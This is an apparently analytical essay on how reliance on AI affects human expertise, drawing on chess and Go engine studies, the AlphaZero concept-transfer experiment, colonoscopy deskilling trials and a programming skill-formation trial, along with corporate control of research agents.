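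A reader of her essay objects that another layer of AI tools could apply new theories fruitfully, so it is unclear why human scientists have to. This is a good objection if the aim is only to produce better drugs or batteries, but not if the aim is for people to understand the world. People would also need some way to judge the additional layer.

Losing a skill does not always harm a field. Few economists can still invert a large matrix by hand, but they know what the computer is doing and can check a small example. Losing the ability to tell whether an experiment really tests a hypothesis would be more serious, because people need that ability to supervise AI. Tool-aided research mostly puts skills such as coding and data analysis at risk. Autonomous research would also leave people with less practice in choosing questions, interpreting results and noticing that something is wrong.

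The damage could take a long time to appear. If a field stopped training scientists today, and its current members were spread evenly across 40-year careers, half of them would still be working in 20 years. Teams that use AI have fewer junior scientists, which could be an early sign of such a decline or could mean only that each team needs fewer people. It is easier to measure how quickly individuals lose a skill, and researchers have begun to do so in games and medicine.

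Hardwig's argument suggests that nobody can be independent of experts in everything, but people can choose where to stay independent. A scientific community could make the same choice, for example by funding some research done without AI in fields where mistakes would be most dangerous, even though the work would be slower.

### Who controls the research agents

Scientists who depend on AI also depend on whoever owns it. In *Beyond Navier-Stokes*, published a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Bowne-Anderson (2026) asked who controls scientific discovery and linked AI's successes in mathematics to corporate power.

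Expensive equipment has always given its owners some control over research. The experiments in Hardwig's example cost perhaps $10 million. No single university or national laboratory could have carried them out, so physicists shared the facility, the work and the credit among institutions in several countries. But in the Navier–Stokes work, a single company chose the problem, ran the agents and decided when to publish.

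AI companies also influence research that uses AI as a tool, because they can raise prices, withdraw a model or restrict its use. But a scientist who loses access to one chatbot can usually switch to another or continue more slowly without it. If autonomous systems did most of the research in a field, their owners could largely decide which questions the field studied. A few executives might then set the broad directions of science, instead of thousands of scientists and public funding agencies.

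Owners could also keep results secret. Walker does not count something as scientific knowledge if it exists in only one mind and cannot be shared. A discovery that a company could share but does not is not much more useful to other scientists. The disputes over Navier–Stokes and the ART enzyme system also gave other scientists a reason to withhold unfinished work.

No single company will probably control discovery completely. At least two companies have systems capable of major mathematical results. Companies also publish discoveries to attract customers and investors, and OpenAI made its 722 papers public. Anyone can check and use a published proof without paying the company whose system found it.

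That protection is weaker when people cannot understand what they receive. If chemists understand a new drug, they can modify it after the patent expires, whoever discovered it. If they don't, they may have to go back to the system's owner whenever they want to adapt the drug or find out why it failed. Publishing the formula would not end their dependence. Public access to capable research agents would help, as shared accelerators did in physics, and so would requiring companies to deposit an agent's full reasoning along with its results.

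Hardwig noted that when people cannot assess an expert's arguments, they ask instead whether the expert is biased or dishonest. Other experts have less need to ask this because they can test the arguments themselves. The less people understand AI's discoveries, the more they will have to judge those discoveries by the motives of the companies that own the systems.

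## What chess, Go and trials of skill show about dependence

Chess players have had programs that outplay them for about twenty years, and Go players for about ten. They face two of the kinds of dependence that scientists may face. They trust a program's judgement when they cannot follow it, and they could lose the skill to find good moves themselves. Game records show every move, so researchers can measure whether players have improved or declined. Trials with doctors and programmers measure similar changes in skill in ordinary work.

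### The human-engine team and its end

In the late 1950s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within a decade. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could calculate 200 million moves a second, beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, its play in the second game surprised Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating. But he had won the first game, so the gap between them was still small. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) recounts that by the early 2000s top players said they could no longer beat the best chess programs, or "engines", running on an ordinary PC.

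For some years, teams of a person and a chess engine, called "centaurs", could still beat either alone. Carter describes a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. The amateurs almost certainly didn't know more chess than the grandmasters, so they probably contributed through how they used the computers, such as by choosing which lines to examine further.

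Carter dates the end of this period to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat every competitor. After that, he writes, a human partner added nothing. He gives no measurements, so the date is approximate. A partner changes the result only by overruling the engine, which helps only if the person is right more than half the time, assuming all such decisions matter equally. People are right less often as engines improve. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship held it for the last time in 2024, saying that making the programs stronger had "no real research value".

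Carter thinks AI in science is now entering its own centaur phase and expects it to be short. If he is right, autonomous research will replace tool-aided research once scientists' corrections do more harm than good. In chess, AlphaZero came about twelve years after the amateurs' victory.

### Stronger players who still rely on engines

Human players did not get worse when engines overtook them. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of the best engines. Their play improved fairly steadily throughout. Only the youngest top players made a marked jump in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet arrived. The benefit of the neural-network engines of the late 2010s is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no significant effect on the best players while its introduction claims a marked improvement.

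Young players also reach the top sooner. Bobby Fischer set the record for youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and it stood until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Engines, databases and online opponents all spread at about the same time, so nobody can attribute the whole change to engines. Bilalić and colleagues cite better evidence from the 1980s, when West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not.

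Today's grandmasters rely on chess engine evaluations to see who is winning. Carter reports that top engines often make moves "too far past the human frontier" for people to understand fully. Players study and use these moves anyway, because the engines get much better results than they do.

#### Go after AlphaGo

Go gives a clearer before and after, because strong programs arrived suddenly. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program, KataGo, to score each move:

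decision quality = 100% − (win rate after the program's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If the best move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scores 97. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made a game different from every earlier game in the database and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 scores 50.

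Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the programs arrived, the move that first departed from a known sequence scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09, because these novel moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

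Players might simply have memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of human moves matched the program's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, which a memorised sequence would not cover.

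Memorising cannot explain all of this, though players do copy programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program. The two findings are compatible, because a player can break with human tradition by playing more like a machine. If everyone learns from the same few programs, play could eventually become more uniform, even though it first became more varied.

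The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment that makes it much more likely. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

The improvement has not brought people close to the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares them by Elo rating, which predicts the result of a match from the difference between two players' ratings. No human has passed 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185:

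expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)) ≈ 1 in 1,600

The formula is unreliable for such a large gap, but the best human would lose practically every game. So Go players have become more skilled but still depend just as much on programs for the final judgment of a position.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Players usually learn from engines by looking at their moves and guessing the reasons. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the reasons from the program itself. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the two at every step t:

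v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse line. Among the directions that met this condition, Schut and colleagues preferred those that involved few of the network's units, and they treated each one as a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts were no use for teaching. Some were already familiar to people, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent. They then removed the 27.1 per cent of the remainder that fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

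Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

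Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, bringing his bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that weakness made a queen sacrifice worthwhile.

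Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. The grandmasters might also have learned only to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured agreement with the program, not success in games.

Even so, the result weighs against the idea that people can only obey a superior machine. Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or an explanation for any concept, yet they could often apply it to new positions. That nearly passes de Regt's test of intelligibility. But this required a research team, a deliberate search for teachable concepts and four of the world's best players.

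### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence of skill loss. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards.

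A drop of 6 percentage points matters to patients, because a missed adenoma may become a cancer. But the study only compared two periods, so a different mix of patients, the season or some other change could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive whenever the AI was off, which they might quickly reverse.

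A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
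|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for which doctors did the procedures, their rate afterwards was almost the same as at the start, although the unadjusted rate was higher. This suggests no measurable gain or loss in skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much.

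The Norwegian results do not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the low end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as much as in Poland. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss. The Norwegian trial had the better design for this question because it followed each doctor through all three phases, but three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

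Training may matter more than exposure. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI keeps people from acquiring a new skill, which is a different problem from losing an old one. In a randomized trial for an Anthropic research programme, they asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and half had only web search and instructions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

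The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks, and did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by having to fix these errors themselves. Anthropic stresses that people will need the same skills to catch mistakes in AI's work.

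The average hides large differences within the AI group:

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
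| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These scores average about 51 per cent, which puts the group without AI at about 66 per cent. The people who used AI to understand the library therefore learned about as much as those without it. But they chose their own approach, and better programmers may be more likely to ask good questions. Each row also covers very few people.

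The trial lasted about an hour, and the programmers earned a flat fee for learning a library they might never need. Someone whose job depended on the library might have tried harder to learn it. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, though, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when an agent does the whole task.

Newer work on other tasks supports the same distinction. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment that tested people on logic puzzles without AI, before and after a period when they could ask it for help. People learned less when the help replaced their own reasoning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in skill, depending on whether they used it to practise or to avoid practising.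 Supervised contests that ban AI seem to reveal this difference, although the more talented programmers may also be the ones who practise.

#### Practice and tests without AI

Chess and Go players have two advantages over the programmers who let AI write everything. They can work out a move first and then use the engine to find what was wrong with it, and they regularly have to play without help, in public, for a score. The evidence for lasting competence comes mainly from people with these advantages, while the evidence for decline comes from routine use at work and from people trying to finish a task quickly, which is how a busy scientist is likely to use AI.

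A laboratory could copy both advantages. A student could write down her own interpretation of an experiment before asking for the AI's, and sometimes look for flaws in an experimental design without AI. This may be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and 25 per cent did in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem only by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Researchers asked to do some of their work without AI would face the same temptation.

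Without such tests, scientists might not notice a decline in their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that dedicated teaching software routinely records what users learn, but the general AI assistants most students use do not. A scientist's papers would not show the decline either, because AI could keep the quality of the papers high.

### From games to science

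Scientists get much less of the quick feedback that helps chess and Go players learn. A game has fixed rules and an engine can score any move at once, so a player who misunderstands an engine's idea usually finds out within the hour. A biologist may need years of experiments to discover that they misunderstood an AI system's hypothesis, and may never discover it.

Mathematics is the research field most like chess, because Lean can check a finished proof without human judgement. If partnerships between people and AI end anywhere soon, they will probably end first in proving theorems. The chess record is weaker evidence about biology, where people still do physical work that AI cannot, and about choosing problems, where no program can show that one choice was better.

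Carter adds that a stronger engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a stronger scientific intelligence could change the concepts scientists use. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that science occasionally goes through revolutions in which the new theory uses different concepts from the old one. Germ theory, for example, explained disease by organisms too small to see. Such changes used to take generations, and Carter fears that AI could compress them into years or months.

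The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions because people and program use the same board and the same moves, which limits what the experiment can show about teaching in other fields. Schut and colleagues note that those fields may need a new language before AI can pass on what it has found. A grandmaster can also adopt an engine's move without anyone's permission, but scientific results have to persuade people who are not experts in the new concepts, such as the regulators and doctors who must accept a new treatment before a hospital can use it.

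Chess and Go also give people a reason to stay skilled that science may not. Tournaments forbid players to consult engines because spectators want to see people compete, so players still need their own skill. Go became more popular after AlphaGo's victory. In medical research, by contrast, patients want a cure and mostly do not care who discovers it. If research agents could find cures more cheaply, preserving human research skill would require funders to pay for it as a safeguard.
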